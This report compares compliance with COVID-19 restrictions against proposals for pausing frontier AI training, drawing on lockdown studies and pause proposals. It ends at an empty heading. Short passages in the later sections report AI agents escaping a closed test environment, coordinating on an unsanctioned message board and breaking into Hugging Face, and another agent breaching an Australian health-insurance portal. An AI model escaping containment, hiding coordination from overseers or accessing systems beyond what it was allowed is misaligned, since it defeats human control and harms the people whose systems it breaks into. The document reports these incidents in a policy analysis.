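# What compliance with COVID-19 restrictions in different countries implies for enforcing a pause on frontier AI

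## Pandemic restrictions, AI pauses and what compliance means in each

Between 2020 and 2022, nearly every government tried to slow the spread of COVID-19 by restricting how people moved, met, worked and travelled. Compliance varied widely between countries. Many governments imposed similar measures at about the same time, and phone data, surveys and police files recorded some of what followed, so the pandemic provides unusually rich evidence of how people behave when a state suddenly forbids ordinary activities.

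Some researchers and AI company employees want governments to be able to restrict the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of building stronger ones. A pause, or moratorium, would be a binding halt to training models beyond a set scale or capability. No government has yet imposed one, so evidence about whether companies and states would comply has to come from other cases.

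The pandemic is an imperfect comparison for an AI pause. No known study directly tests whether the things that made people obey COVID-19 rules would also work on AI companies. Any conclusion about AI companies drawn from the pandemic is therefore an inference, and its strength depends on how similar the two situations are on the point in question.

### Kinds of restriction and the Stringency Index

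The standard record of pandemic rules is the Oxford COVID-19 Government Response Tracker, a database that more than four hundred volunteers compiled from news reports and official announcements. *Variation in government responses to COVID-19* (Hale, Petherick and colleagues, 2022) lists the tracker's eight kinds of closure policy: school closures, workplace closures, cancelled public events, limits on the size of gatherings, closed public transport, stay-at-home requirements, limits on movement within the country and controls on international travel. Some governments also banned the sale of certain goods, as South Africa did with alcohol and tobacco for parts of 2020, but the tracker has no separate indicator for such bans.

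Pandemic restrictions depended on compliance from very different groups. A stay-at-home order applies to every resident at all hours. A workplace closure applies mainly to owners, who are fewer and whose premises inspectors can visit. A border closure depends heavily on the state's own officers. Of these, an AI pause would be most like closing a small number of very large workplaces, which is a reason to be careful about applying evidence from households.

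The Stringency Index condenses the record into a score from 0 to 100 for each country on each day. Hale, Angrist and colleagues (2021), in *A Global Panel Database of Pandemic Policies (Oxford COVID-19 Government Response Tracker)*, set out how it works. The index is the plain average of nine scores, one for each of the eight closure policies and one for public information campaigns. Coders place each policy on a short scale that starts at 0 for no measure and rises to the strictest version. For most policies they subtract half a point if the rule covers only part of the country. Then they rescale:

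score = 100 × (level − 0.5 if the rule is only regional) ÷ highest level on the scale

On the stay-at-home scale, which runs from 0 to 3, a nationwide order at level 2 scores 67 and adds 7.4 points to the index. The same order in a single province scores 50 and adds 5.6 points. A country that locks down one region can therefore score almost as high as one that locks down everywhere. Hale and colleagues warn users about this problem in large and varied countries, and they coded the states of Brazil and the United States separately to avoid it.

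Equal weighting is a simplification, but it appears to do little harm. When the team let a statistical model estimate the weights from the data, its scores correlated with the simple index at 0.98. The index loses more important detail in other ways. In spring 2020, Britain and France received the same stay-at-home code, although French residents had to fill in a form before leaving the house and British residents did not. The tracker also covers both law and official advice, so part of a country's score may come from requests that nobody could be punished for ignoring.

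Most importantly, the index measures the rules that governments announced. Hale and colleagues state that their data do not measure how well governments enforced those rules or how far people complied, so a score of 80 is evidence of strict rules but not of an obedient population.

### Mobility data, surveys and fines

For obedience itself, researchers have turned to three kinds of evidence, and each has a bias of its own.

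Mobility data are phone-location records that show how much people moved about. Hale and colleagues compared these records with their policy indices and found that when policy was stricter, people spent more time at home and made fewer visits to shops, workplaces, stations and parks. They compared each country with itself over time and allowed for calendar effects, but still called the associations "merely suggestive". When deaths rise, governments tighten the rules, and in the same week frightened people choose to stay at home, so mobility data alone cannot show how much of the change is due to the rules. Hale and colleagues ran further models that control for new daily deaths, which helps, but the daily death count is only a rough measure of how frightened people were.

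A second, less discussed weakness of phone records is that they track movement, while much of what governments banned was something else. A man who drives forty minutes to a permitted job appears non-compliant in the data, and a family that holds a forbidden party at home appears compliant.

Surveys can capture such conduct by asking people about it. *Perceived Effectiveness, Restrictiveness, and Compliance with Containment Measures against the Covid-19 Pandemic* (Georgieva, Lantta et al., 2021) reports a survey of 9,543 people in 11 countries about 44 measures. Respondents rated their own compliance from 0 to 10 for the measures that had affected them. Dutch respondents reported the lowest compliance with almost all measures and Indian respondents the highest.

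These results don't reliably show that Indians obeyed more than the Dutch. The team recruited respondents through personal networks and Facebook advertisements. Women made up 71% of the sample, and 60% of respondents had a university degree, so the Indian group in particular is unlikely to represent India's population. Only about a fifth of respondents completed the follow-up two months later, and they may well care more about rules than those who dropped out. Respondents also rated their own compliance, which adds a bias that no sampling method can remove. Admitting a breach means admitting to antisocial behaviour and sometimes to an offence, so people have a reason to overstate their compliance. The strength of that reason probably varies between countries with the penalties and social pressure, which would make even a ranking of countries doubtful.

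Fines are weaker evidence of compliance than they look. Each one records a breach that an officer thought he could prove, but the number of fines also depends on the number of officers, their instructions and how easily they can spot an offence. A police force that issues no fines may have a law-abiding public or may not be enforcing the rules. A French officer who can ask to see the form, for example, will catch offences that a British officer would have to argue about. A rise in fines can therefore reflect more disobedience or more enforcement, and we can't tell which from the figures alone.

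Findings about compliance with COVID-19 restrictions are most reliable when measures with different biases agree. Compliance would be similarly hard to measure under an AI pause, because a company that trains fewer models may be obeying the law, or it may be short of chips, money or ideas.

### Why frontier training needs thousands of chips

Developers train an AI model by running an automated process that goes through very large amounts of data and adjusts the model's weights, the hundreds of billions or trillions of numbers that determine its behaviour. The size of a training run is usually measured by the total number of arithmetic operations the computers perform, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can perform about 10^15 FLOP per second. Policy writers use the "H100-equivalent" as a unit of computing power.

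Even at that speed, a single H100 would need about 32 years to perform 10^24 operations, so developers split the work among many chips. The chips have to be specialised because training consists mostly of multiplications that a processor can do in parallel, and because the chips must exchange results quickly and hold the model in fast memory.

The most detailed proposal for a pause relies on this dependence. It is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), from the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that favours halting the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues calculate that 16 H100 chips, on realistic but optimistic assumptions, would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two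 years to reach 10^24. At that rate, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take those chips two centuries, and finishing it in a hundred days would require nearly 12,000 chips.

A government that wants to control frontier training can count the physical inputs, which are expensive and come from a concentrated supply chain. Lockdowns had no equivalent, since anyone can leave a house.

This advantage may shrink. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of capability by two-thirds each year. If that continued for three years, a training run of 10^24 FLOP would produce a model that would have taken 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP at the start. Developers could then comply with a fixed limit on computation and still train more capable models each year.

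### What a pause, a compute limit and pacing would each forbid

Under a pause, companies may not push capabilities past the set level by any means. A compute limit is a narrower rule that legally caps the computation used to train a model. Companies may still train any model below the cap and, unless a separate rule stops them, find methods that get more out of the same computation.

Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of capabilities without stopping it, though some writers use the word more broadly. In *How to pace the US frontier*, written for the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI forecasts and policy plans, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) apply it to any measure that moderates when AIs above a given capability level appear. The first of their four options is a temporary pause, in which companies would have to stop improving their models, including internal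 ones. One way to enforce this would be to require companies to use all their computing power for inference, that is, running finished models for outside customers.

Their other options allow progress to continue. The government could require a company to devote, say, 70% of its computing power to outside customers and 25% to safety work whose code and outputs it publishes, which leaves 5% for everything else. It could forbid companies to use a new model to automate AI research until perhaps nine months after the model finishes training. Or it could set a maximum level of risk, for example less than a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month, and have outside assessors judge whether each company stays under it.

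Lifland and colleagues consider the risk limit the best of these if officials execute it well, but they acknowledge that it is also the hardest to enforce because risk assessment is subjective. An auditor who finds a training run during a total pause has found a breach, but if an auditor puts the monthly risk at 1.2% and the company puts it at 0.8%, they first have to settle whose estimate is right.

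### The draft agreement of November 2025

Scher and colleagues combine a compute limit with controls on chips and on research. Their draft treaty has three bands for training:

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Needs advance approval, and inspectors may monitor it |
| Below 10^22 FLOP | Free |

For the middle band, a developer would have to hand over its training code, give supervised access to its data and estimate the total computation before starting. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to be on site and approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only techniques from an approved list. A separate cap of 10^23 FLOP would apply to further training of models that existed before the agreement. Companies and hobbyists already have copies of many of these models, and the drafters see no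 feasible way to take them back, so they aim to prevent large improvements instead.

The chip rules support the training rules. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, could operate only in a declared and monitored facility. Governments would have 120 days to find and consolidate all such clusters. Someone with fewer chips could in theory still break the training ban, but would have to run them continuously for about two years to reach the ceiling. The proposal also calls for a ban on research that advances towards superintelligence, since better algorithms would otherwise make the limit ineffective. A council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the arrangement, and either country could veto a decision. The treaty's technical body could exempt activities it considers safe, such as work on self-driving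 vehicles and medical technology.

The draft's ceiling is below the amount of training compute companies were already using when the draft appeared. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24. To comply, companies would have to give up an existing line of business, as airlines and restaurants did in 2020, which is harder than dropping a plan. The halt could also last for decades, far longer than any lockdown.

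The drafters call their numbers best guesses that need further study, and they concede that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

### The position in December 2026

As of early December 2026, no government had imposed a binding pause on training frontier AI models. The US government had shown that summer that it could hold back finished models. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials forced OpenAI to delay the full release of one of its models. These measures limited who could use a model, but companies remained free to train new ones.

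In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a closed environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A week after OpenAI disclosed the incident, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,224 signatories, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

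The signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but did not ask anyone to slow down immediately. They explained that competition puts each company and each country under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Peter Wildeford, a policy specialist who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they wanted the option of slowing down later, with a third party to support it, rather than a pause.

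The letter is modest evidence about future compliance. Many people who would be subject to a restriction accept that one may become necessary, and few bar owners could have said the same in February 2020. But an employee risks little by requesting tools that do not yet exist, and signing does not commit their employer to anything.

Amodei (2026) went further in September, proposing three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Each frontier company would first give outside evaluators the kind of continuing access that employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree, with government support, on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He added that pacing means taking enough time to make models safe, and having outsiders confirm that companies have done so, rather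 than halting training.

At the end of November, Amodei turned this into an outline for legislation. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) names five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI systems that improve AI systems, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. The speed limit is a waiting period before a company may use a new model to help build the next one. Amodei suggested 60 to 90 days for the law (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*). Anthropic has adopted 14 days for itself, a period that could grow, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026).

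Amodei rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology has great benefits and that companies can build it safely. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, instead calls for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, then trying to negotiate an international slowdown.

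Much of the dispute is about how much time safety research needs. In his September essay, Amodei argued that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. If so, much depends on whether a few American companies obey their own government. Lifland expects the research to need many years, longer than the American lead over China, so he thinks no domestic law can be enough. On his view, it also matters whether rival governments keep their agreements with each other.

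### Adoption, obedience and treaty compliance

Compliance can mean adoption, obedience or treaty compliance, and the pandemic produced separate evidence on each. Adoption is a government's decision to impose a restriction, which the Stringency Index measures. Obedience is whether the people or firms under the restriction follow it, which researchers estimate from mobility data, surveys and fines. Treaty compliance is whether states keep their commitments to one another. In the pandemic, the main commitments were the International Health Regulations, the binding World Health Organization rules on how states report and respond to outbreaks.

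A country can do well on one kind of compliance and badly on another. Its government may adopt strict rules that citizens ignore, or withhold information from neighbouring countries while its citizens follow the rules carefully. A finding about how households behaved in lockdown can therefore support, at most, an inference about how companies would behave under a pause. It is not evidence about whether the US and Chinese governments would honour an agreement.

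One clause of the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose involves both obedience and treaty compliance. Each state promises not to conduct banned training itself and not to permit anyone in its jurisdiction to do so. A state could break the first promise with a secret government project even if every private company obeyed the law, and it could break the second through weak enforcement, without intending to cheat. The domestic proposals of Lifland and colleagues avoid this complication because they require only adoption and obedience.

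Lockdowns and pauses also differ in how much compliance they need. A lockdown still slows an epidemic when some people break it. Scher and colleagues hold that a single superintelligence, built by anyone anywhere, could kill everyone, and on that premise even one successful violation defeats the purpose of a pause. People who think the danger is smaller or more gradual can accept some violations. A company that trains in secret also gains more the more its rivals comply, whereas someone who visits a friend during lockdown enjoys it about as much whether or not the neighbours stay in.

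| | Lockdown | Pause on frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who must obey | Residents and businesses | AI companies, owners of large chip clusters, researchers and governments themselves |
| How many they are | The whole population | A small number of frontier companies; thousands or tens of thousands of people with the research skills, by the estimate of Scher and colleagues |
| Who suffers the harm of a breach | The person who breaks the rule and anyone that person infects | Possibly everyone, though experts dispute how likely this is |
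| Who gains by cheating | A person who keeps an income or sees friends; a business that stays open | A company or state that pulls ahead of rivals who obey |

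## Why most governments adopted restrictions within weeks

In March 2020, much of Europe went from scattered local measures to national lockdowns in about two weeks. Italy ordered a strict nationwide lockdown on 11 March, when it had over 12,000 confirmed cases. France followed on 17 March with almost 8,000 and Germany on 23 March with about 29,000, according to *To lockdown or not to lockdown*, a comparison of responses in the European Union. *Precaution and proportionality in pandemic politics* (Cronert, 2022) followed 170 countries from late January, and by 7 April only Nicaragua had neither ordered nor advised any schools to close.

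Governments moved quickly by their own standards, but the virus still had time to spread. The average European country locked down nine days after its first death, and *The scale and dynamics of COVID-19 epidemics across Europe* estimates that a typical epidemic grew more than tenfold in that time.

### Copying the neighbours

The uniform timing is odd because the countries had very different numbers of infections, hospital beds and old people, and nobody knew how well each measure worked. *Explaining the homogeneous diffusion of COVID-19 nonpharmaceutical interventions across heterogeneous countries* (Sebhatu, Wennberg and colleagues, 2020) examines whether governments were responding to their own outbreaks or to each other. It covers 36 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, between 15 January and 30 March 2020. Almost 80% of these countries adopted the same four restrictions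 within two weeks.

One statistical model estimates how likely a government that had not yet adopted a nationwide measure was to do so on a given day. This daily rate was 32% higher for each country in the same region that had already adopted the measure (95% confidence interval: 13% to 54%). The effects multiply, so three such countries would more than double the rate (1.32³ ≈ 2.3). The model controls for the country's deaths, wealth, inequality, age structure, population density and hospital beds. A country's own death rate predicted adoption poorly, and using confirmed cases instead of deaths did not change the main results.

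Sebhatu and colleagues interpret this as governments copying each other under uncertainty. A minister who closes schools in the same week as other countries is hard to blame if the closure proves a mistake, while one who waits may have to explain why the country acted last.

Governments may also have acted at similar times for reasons other than imitation. Neighbouring countries tend to catch a virus at about the same time, and a government that sees hospitals filling up across the border learns what its own may face within two weeks. Because the model counts time from each country's first confirmed case, news that reached every government on the same date, such as Imperial College London's forecast of 16 March, could make the number of earlier adopters look more influential than it was. Sebhatu and colleagues checked one such date, the World Health Organization's declaration of a pandemic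 on 11 March, and their main results held. They also found that adoptions across the whole OECD had a weaker effect than adoptions nearby. This fits the idea that governments compare themselves with their neighbours, but the data can't show whether they were imitating those neighbours or learning from them.

### Capable governments waited longer

In Europe, the states with more effective governments adopted restrictions later. *Government capacity, societal trust or party preferences* (Toshkov, Carroll and Yesilkagit, 2021) compared up to 31 countries by the number of confirmed cases each had when it closed its schools and when it locked down. A country one standard deviation higher on the World Bank's measure of government effectiveness had almost 200% more cases when it closed its schools. A country one standard deviation higher on trust between citizens had 240% more. Countries with higher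 scores for health security were also slower to act.

Toshkov and colleagues suggest that weaker governments knew they could not handle a major outbreak and so imposed heavy restrictions early, while stronger ones were overconfident. *An integrated view on society readiness and initial reaction to COVID–19* gives the same account of central and eastern Europe, where governments knew that their hospitals were vulnerable, testing was limited and public trust was low.

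The explanation is plausible, but the evidence on hospitals is mixed. Toshkov and colleagues found that countries with more hospital beds closed their schools earlier, the opposite of what the explanation predicts. Sebhatu and colleagues found that countries with more beds acted later. With at most 31 countries and dozens of possible factors, some of the associations are probably due to chance.

The result for government effectiveness is better supported, because Cronert found it again in his much larger sample. A government as effective as Italy's was expected to close schools about eight days later than one as effective as Egypt's. Cronert argues that a capable state has milder tools to try first, such as testing, tracing and isolating patients, and that its health officials have enough influence to persuade politicians to wait.

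Ministers' medical training may also have affected how quickly governments acted. In one model by Toshkov and colleagues, countries whose health minister or prime minister had medical training closed their schools at roughly a quarter of the case count at which other countries did. Yet governments that routinely brought outside experts into policymaking were slower on average, perhaps because experts worried about a disproportionate response.

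### Whether democracies were slower

Studies disagree about how democracy affected the speed of adoption, partly because they compare different countries. Among OECD members, Sebhatu and colleagues found that each extra point on a 100-point index of electoral democracy cut the daily rate of adoption by about 6%, though this result was barely statistically significant. The more democratic members also responded more to what their neighbours did. *Rights and Deaths* (Cheibub, Hong and Przeworski, 2020) likewise found that democracies reacted more slowly than autocracies, and that the most solid democracies were particularly slow.

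Cronert found instead that democracy sped up school closures. In his global sample, moving from Turkey's level of democracy to Chile's brought closures forward by 8 to 11 days. He attributes this to electoral competition, because politicians who face rivals at the next election fear blame for deaths. His models also separate democracy from government effectiveness. The two often occur together, but he estimates that effectiveness delayed closures. The OECD study did not separate them, so some of the delay it attributes to democracy may be due to effective bureaucracies.

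*Regime type and decisive responses to Covid-19* (Schmotz and Tansey, 2023) ran 3,696 statistical models on data from 186 countries and found almost no evidence that regime type affected how fast or how firmly governments acted. *COVID-19 and democracy* (Sorsa and Kivikoski, 2023) reviewed the early research and called the findings on timing mixed.

The evidence on strictness is a little more consistent. One global study in their review found that the most democratic countries had the mildest restrictions on average. Another found that autocracies were stricter before their first case, but that democracies caught up within a week of their own first case. Cheibub and colleagues concluded that many democracies resorted to the same measures as autocracies once the threat of death became severe enough.

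Regime type is therefore a poor basis for predicting whether the US or Chinese government would be more willing to adopt a pause on AI. This inference rests on school closures and lockdowns, but the pandemic record gives no strong reason to think that elections prevent a government from imposing drastic restrictions.

### Governments that refused

Sweden, Belarus, Tanzania and Brazil's federal government all declined to follow the common pattern in 2020, for different reasons.

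Sweden accepted that the virus was dangerous, but relied more on advice than on orders. It kept schools for younger children open and never imposed a general lockdown, though it did ban large gatherings. Toshkov and colleagues note that Swedish decisions were explicitly based on trust, because the state has less need to compel citizens who will follow recommendations and press each other to do the same. Sweden's public agencies also had unusual influence. Sorsa and Kivikoski summarise research finding that strong-willed agency heads, rather than the government, were shaping policy.

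In Belarus, President Alexander Lukashenko denied there was a serious problem. *Social remittances during COVID-19* recounts that he asked whether anyone could show the virus existed and recommended vodka and the sauna. The country held its Victory Day parade on schedule and imposed no lockdown.

Tanzania began with fairly ordinary measures. President John Magufuli closed schools, banned most public gatherings and suspended international flights, but kept places of worship open because, he said, "that's where there is true healing". The government soon dropped its restrictions, according to *Contesting the crisis narrative*. *Global Health Security amid COVID-19* also describes Magufuli's public doubts about imported masks and testing kits.

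Brazil's president, Jair Bolsonaro, called the disease a "little flu" and refused to introduce national restrictions. *Comparing the Scope and Efficacy of COVID-19 Response Strategies in 16 Countries* reports that he insisted the economic damage would be worse than the epidemic. Brazilian states and cities imposed restrictions anyway, while he discouraged people from following them, according to *Investigating the ‘Bolsonaro effect’ on the spread of the Covid-19 pandemic*.

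All four positions could easily reappear in a debate about AI. A government might trust its companies to restrain themselves, deny that the danger exists, distrust the foreign inspectors and monitoring equipment that come with an agreement, or decide that a pause would cost too much. The last seems most likely in a country with a large AI industry.

### Would governments copy an AI pause?

Governments sometimes accept a very costly restriction while its benefits are uncertain, as dozens did within days of each other in March 2020. If they were partly copying one another, a first country to pause AI might make it easier for others to follow. This inference assumes, as seems likely, that politicians would again be unsure how well the measure worked and would again prefer to share the blame for it.

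Countries have less incentive to follow one another into an AI pause than they had with lockdowns. A lockdown reduced a country's own infections even if its neighbours stayed open, but a country that halts frontier training while a rival continues gets little protection from a dangerous model built abroad, and it falls behind. Staying open also became harder to defend at home once neighbours locked down, whereas a rival's AI pause gives a country more to gain by continuing to train. Countries without frontier companies could pause with little sacrifice, and many might copy one another, but most of them would have no effect on training in the United States or China.

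The delay among capable governments is also discouraging for a pause, if the same pattern holds for AI. Officials who believe they can manage the risks of AI through testing, monitoring and limits on misuse will probably try those first. The parallel is loose, since having a capable health service doesn't show that a state can control AI. But it suggests that better tools for managing AI risk could make governments less willing to adopt a pause, even if the same tools would make a pause easier to enforce.

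### Whether two months was fast enough

In 2020, while the first lockdowns were still in force, AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna compared COVID-19 with a "slow takeoff", a scenario in which AI becomes powerful gradually and gives society time to respond. She argued that governments had the same advantages with the pandemic and wasted them. They failed to apply the lessons of SARS, an earlier coronavirus outbreak, and despite warnings in February, many spent the month without building up protective equipment or testing. There was no consensus that the problem was serious, and articles were still comparing the virus to flu in March. She concluded that unless institutions improved, a gradual arrival of powerful AI might not be much safer than a sudden one.

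Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that most institutions had acted within about two months, from mid-January to mid-March. That was too slow for a virus, but he expected governments to have several years to make the relevant decisions about AI. He also pointed out that people can prevent dangerous AI from being built but cannot choose to stop new diseases from arising. He thought that people could coordinate not to build AI if making it safe proved impossible.

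Shah's third argument was that the pandemic posed many new problems, whereas the causes of dangerous AI behaviour would be familiar by the time they mattered most. Others objected that governments had failed at well-understood tasks such as stocking masks, and he conceded that this counted against his argument. He also acknowledged a weakness in his argument about time. AI might never produce a crisis that forces quick decisions, and warning signs might lead governments to act on a problem narrower than the risk of human extinction.

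The adoption studies support Shah in that governments can move very quickly once they decide to. But they also support Krakovna, because governments seem to have responded to visible danger nearby and the example of other governments, rather than to early warnings about their own future. If so, extra years help only if something in those years makes the danger visible. By late 2026, more than six years had passed since the exchange, and no government had imposed a pause. This shows that governments can have years of warning without using them to impose a pause, though it doesn't refute Shah, since the moment when they most need to act may still lie ahead.

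Other participants questioned the comparison. One suggested that a virus that spreads around the world in weeks resembles a sudden AI takeoff more than a gradual one. On that view, the failures of early 2020 are weak evidence of how institutions handle a slowly growing risk.

### Gain-of-function research as a test case

Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2022 that if the world could not ban gain-of-function research after COVID-19, it would not coordinate on AI after a comparable warning. In gain-of-function research, scientists make pathogens more dangerous to study them. Soares thought a ban should have been comparatively easy, because the public often pays for the work, few researchers want to do it, and a pandemic had just killed millions of people. AI has enormous commercial interests behind it, and the case for expecting catastrophe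 is more abstract.

Critics answered that this was a single case and that governments often succeed at a hard task while failing at an easier one. Several offered counterexamples, including the bans on chemical weapons and ozone-destroying chemicals. Others replied that things are easy to ban when nobody badly wants them: chemical weapons had limited military use, and industry found substitutes for the ozone-destroying chemicals.

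Nuclear non-proliferation is a harder case for Soares, because many states had strong reasons to want the bomb and few have built one. It also shows that controls on scarce materials and equipment can work, as proposals to limit AI chips assume. But the United States and the Soviet Union already had nuclear weapons and were mostly restraining weaker countries, many of which depended on them for protection. An AI pause would require the leading powers to restrain themselves and give up a source of wealth as well as a weapon.

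The lockdowns count against Soares's argument. Governments closed restaurants, schools and borders, which hurt far larger interests than banning a small field of virology would. Public attention may explain the difference, since voters were demanding protection from the virus in March 2020, while few have ever asked a candidate about gain-of-function research. The pandemic was also an ambiguous warning about laboratories, because scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about whether the virus came from one. A disaster that AI had plainly caused would be a clearer reason to restrict AI.

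Defenders of Soares replied to the counterexamples that AI requires a better response than governments have given to any earlier problem, so a list of past successes is not enough. They wanted evidence that a warning can make governments perform unusually well, and in their view COVID-19 did not provide it. The strength of this argument depends on how hard one thinks the AI problem is, which can't be determined from the pandemic.

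The facts have changed since 2022. In May 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order that ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in China, Iran and other countries that the United States considers a concern or that lack adequate oversight. He also ordered agencies to suspend federal funding for such research elsewhere until a new policy was in place. The American government had previously paused funding for gain-of-function work on influenza, SARS and MERS in 2014, after a series of laboratory accidents, and lifted that pause in 2017.

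So Soares was wrong if he meant that no major government would act, but much of his argument still holds. The order came five years after the first lockdowns. It controls federal money and does not ban privately funded experiments, though it calls for a strategy on those too. No other major government appears to have followed with a general ban, whereas in March 2020 governments copied one another's restrictions. A funding cut would also do little to frontier AI, because private companies pay for most of the training. The earlier pause shows that if an administration restricts AI by its own decision, the restriction can end just as easily.

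### After the Hugging Face break-in

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, is a more direct test. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI itself called the break-in a "warning shot".

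Among other incidents, an OpenAI agent had breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June. The government learned of it only in September, and the prime minister called it "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026).

Governments responded mostly through investigation and litigation. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the Hugging Face attack foreseeable (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, November 2026). Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that month that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as December. The American government's known interventions that summer had held back the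 use or release of finished models.

None of this stopped a company from training a stronger model. In 2020, about six weeks passed between the World Health Organization's declaration of an international emergency on 30 January and the lockdowns of mid-March. More than four months after the break-in, no government had yet adopted an AI pause that others could copy.

This favours Krakovna and Soares over anyone who expected a warning to produce a rapid halt. It counts less against Shah, who had allowed that AI might not trigger a crisis response. The comparison with the pandemic is also unfair in one respect, because the break-in caused no known deaths, while governments in 2020 were watching a daily count of the dead in Italy. An incident that embarrasses a company and damages computer systems is a weak test of what governments would do after an AI disaster that killed thousands of people.

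Companies and their employees reacted sooner than governments, with OpenAI's pause in training and the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. Some of Soares's critics had suggested in 2022 that a warning might change what AI companies do before it changes the law. But a company can end a voluntary pause whenever it chooses, and it has a reason to do so if it expects its rivals to resume training.

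## How far people obeyed orders and how far they acted on fear

Most of the American states and counties that ordered residents to stay at home did so in late March or early April 2020, after shops and restaurants had already lost many of their customers. People who stayed in because they feared infection were complying with the orders, but they would have stayed in anyway. Knowing how much of the pandemic's compliance came from the law and how much from fear helps in judging how much enforcement an AI pause would need.

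### Shops on either side of a border

Mobility data alone can't separate obedience from fear, so economists have looked for people who faced the same outbreak under different rules. Goolsbee and Syverson used phone records of visits to 2.25 million American businesses between March and mid-May 2020 in *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion* (2020). They compared businesses in the same commuting zone, an area within which many people travel to work, but on different sides of a county or state border. In the Quad Cities, for example, Moline and Rock Island in Illinois had a stay-at-home order, while neighbouring Davenport and Bettendorf in Iowa never had one.

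When Goolsbee and Syverson compared each business only with itself over time, an order seemed to cut visits by about half. The estimate fell to about 7% when they compared businesses in the same zone in the same week. Total visits dropped by 60% between the start of March and the middle of April, and they conclude that the orders explain only about a tenth of this drop.

Other patterns in the data point to fear. Visits fell further in counties with more COVID-19 deaths. They fell by over 70% at the busiest fifth of businesses and by about 45% at the quietest fifth, as one would expect if customers were avoiding crowds. Repealing the orders brought few people back. Visits had fallen by 8% when governments imposed the orders and rose by 5% when they lifted them.

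The main objection to this design is that an order can influence people outside the area it covers. A resident of Davenport may work in Moline, watch the same local news and take the Illinois order as a sign that the danger is serious. Her caution is then partly due to the order, but the comparison counts it as voluntary. Orders in one American state do seem to have reduced movement in others. Goolsbee and Syverson also checked whether people under an order drove across the border to shop, which would make the order's effect look larger than it was, and found no increase in the distance customers travelled. The true effect is therefore more likely to be above 7% than below it, though it would have to be several times larger to overturn their conclusion.

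### Denmark and Sweden

Denmark and Sweden had similar outbreaks at first but responded very differently. On 11 March 2020 the Danish government closed schools and much of the public sector, and a week later it shut malls, nightclubs and hairdressers and limited restaurants to takeaway. Sweden restricted restaurants to table service but let most private businesses operate freely.

Andersen, Hansen and colleagues (2020), in *Pandemic, Shutdown and Consumer Spending*, measured the spending of about 860,000 Danske Bank customers in Denmark and Sweden up to 5 April. They used the same days of the previous year to estimate what people would have spent without the pandemic. After adjusting for differences in age, sex and income between the two countries' customers, they found that spending fell by 28.7% in Denmark and 24.8% in Sweden. The difference of 3.9 percentage points, about a seventh of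 the Danish fall, is their estimate of what the Danish shutdown added.

The team examined several ways Denmark and Sweden might differ besides their laws. Their stock markets followed almost the same path, the two governments offered similar subsidies, and unemployment claims rose slightly faster in Denmark. Cross-border shopping was too small to matter, because the Swedish customers had made less than 1% of their card purchases in Denmark before the pandemic.

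A more serious problem is that Sweden also had a policy, which *Social Distancing Policies in the Coronavirus Battle* describes as mostly official advice. The government advised people over 70 to limit close contact and recommended working from home. Some of the fall in Swedish spending was therefore a response to this advice. The comparison shows the effect of adding binding rules to advice, but it can't show how Swedes would have behaved with no government advice at all.

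The average effect was small, but it varied widely by age. People aged 18 to 29 cut their spending by about 10 percentage points more in Denmark than in Sweden, while people over 70 cut theirs by about 5 points less. Andersen and colleagues attribute this to differences in health risk. Young Danes had little to fear from the virus and would have gone out more without the shutdown. Older Danes were already cautious, and the shutdown made shopping safer for them. The law therefore had the most effect on those who were least afraid, and a law pausing AI would probably have to do the same.

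### How far the two results can be trusted

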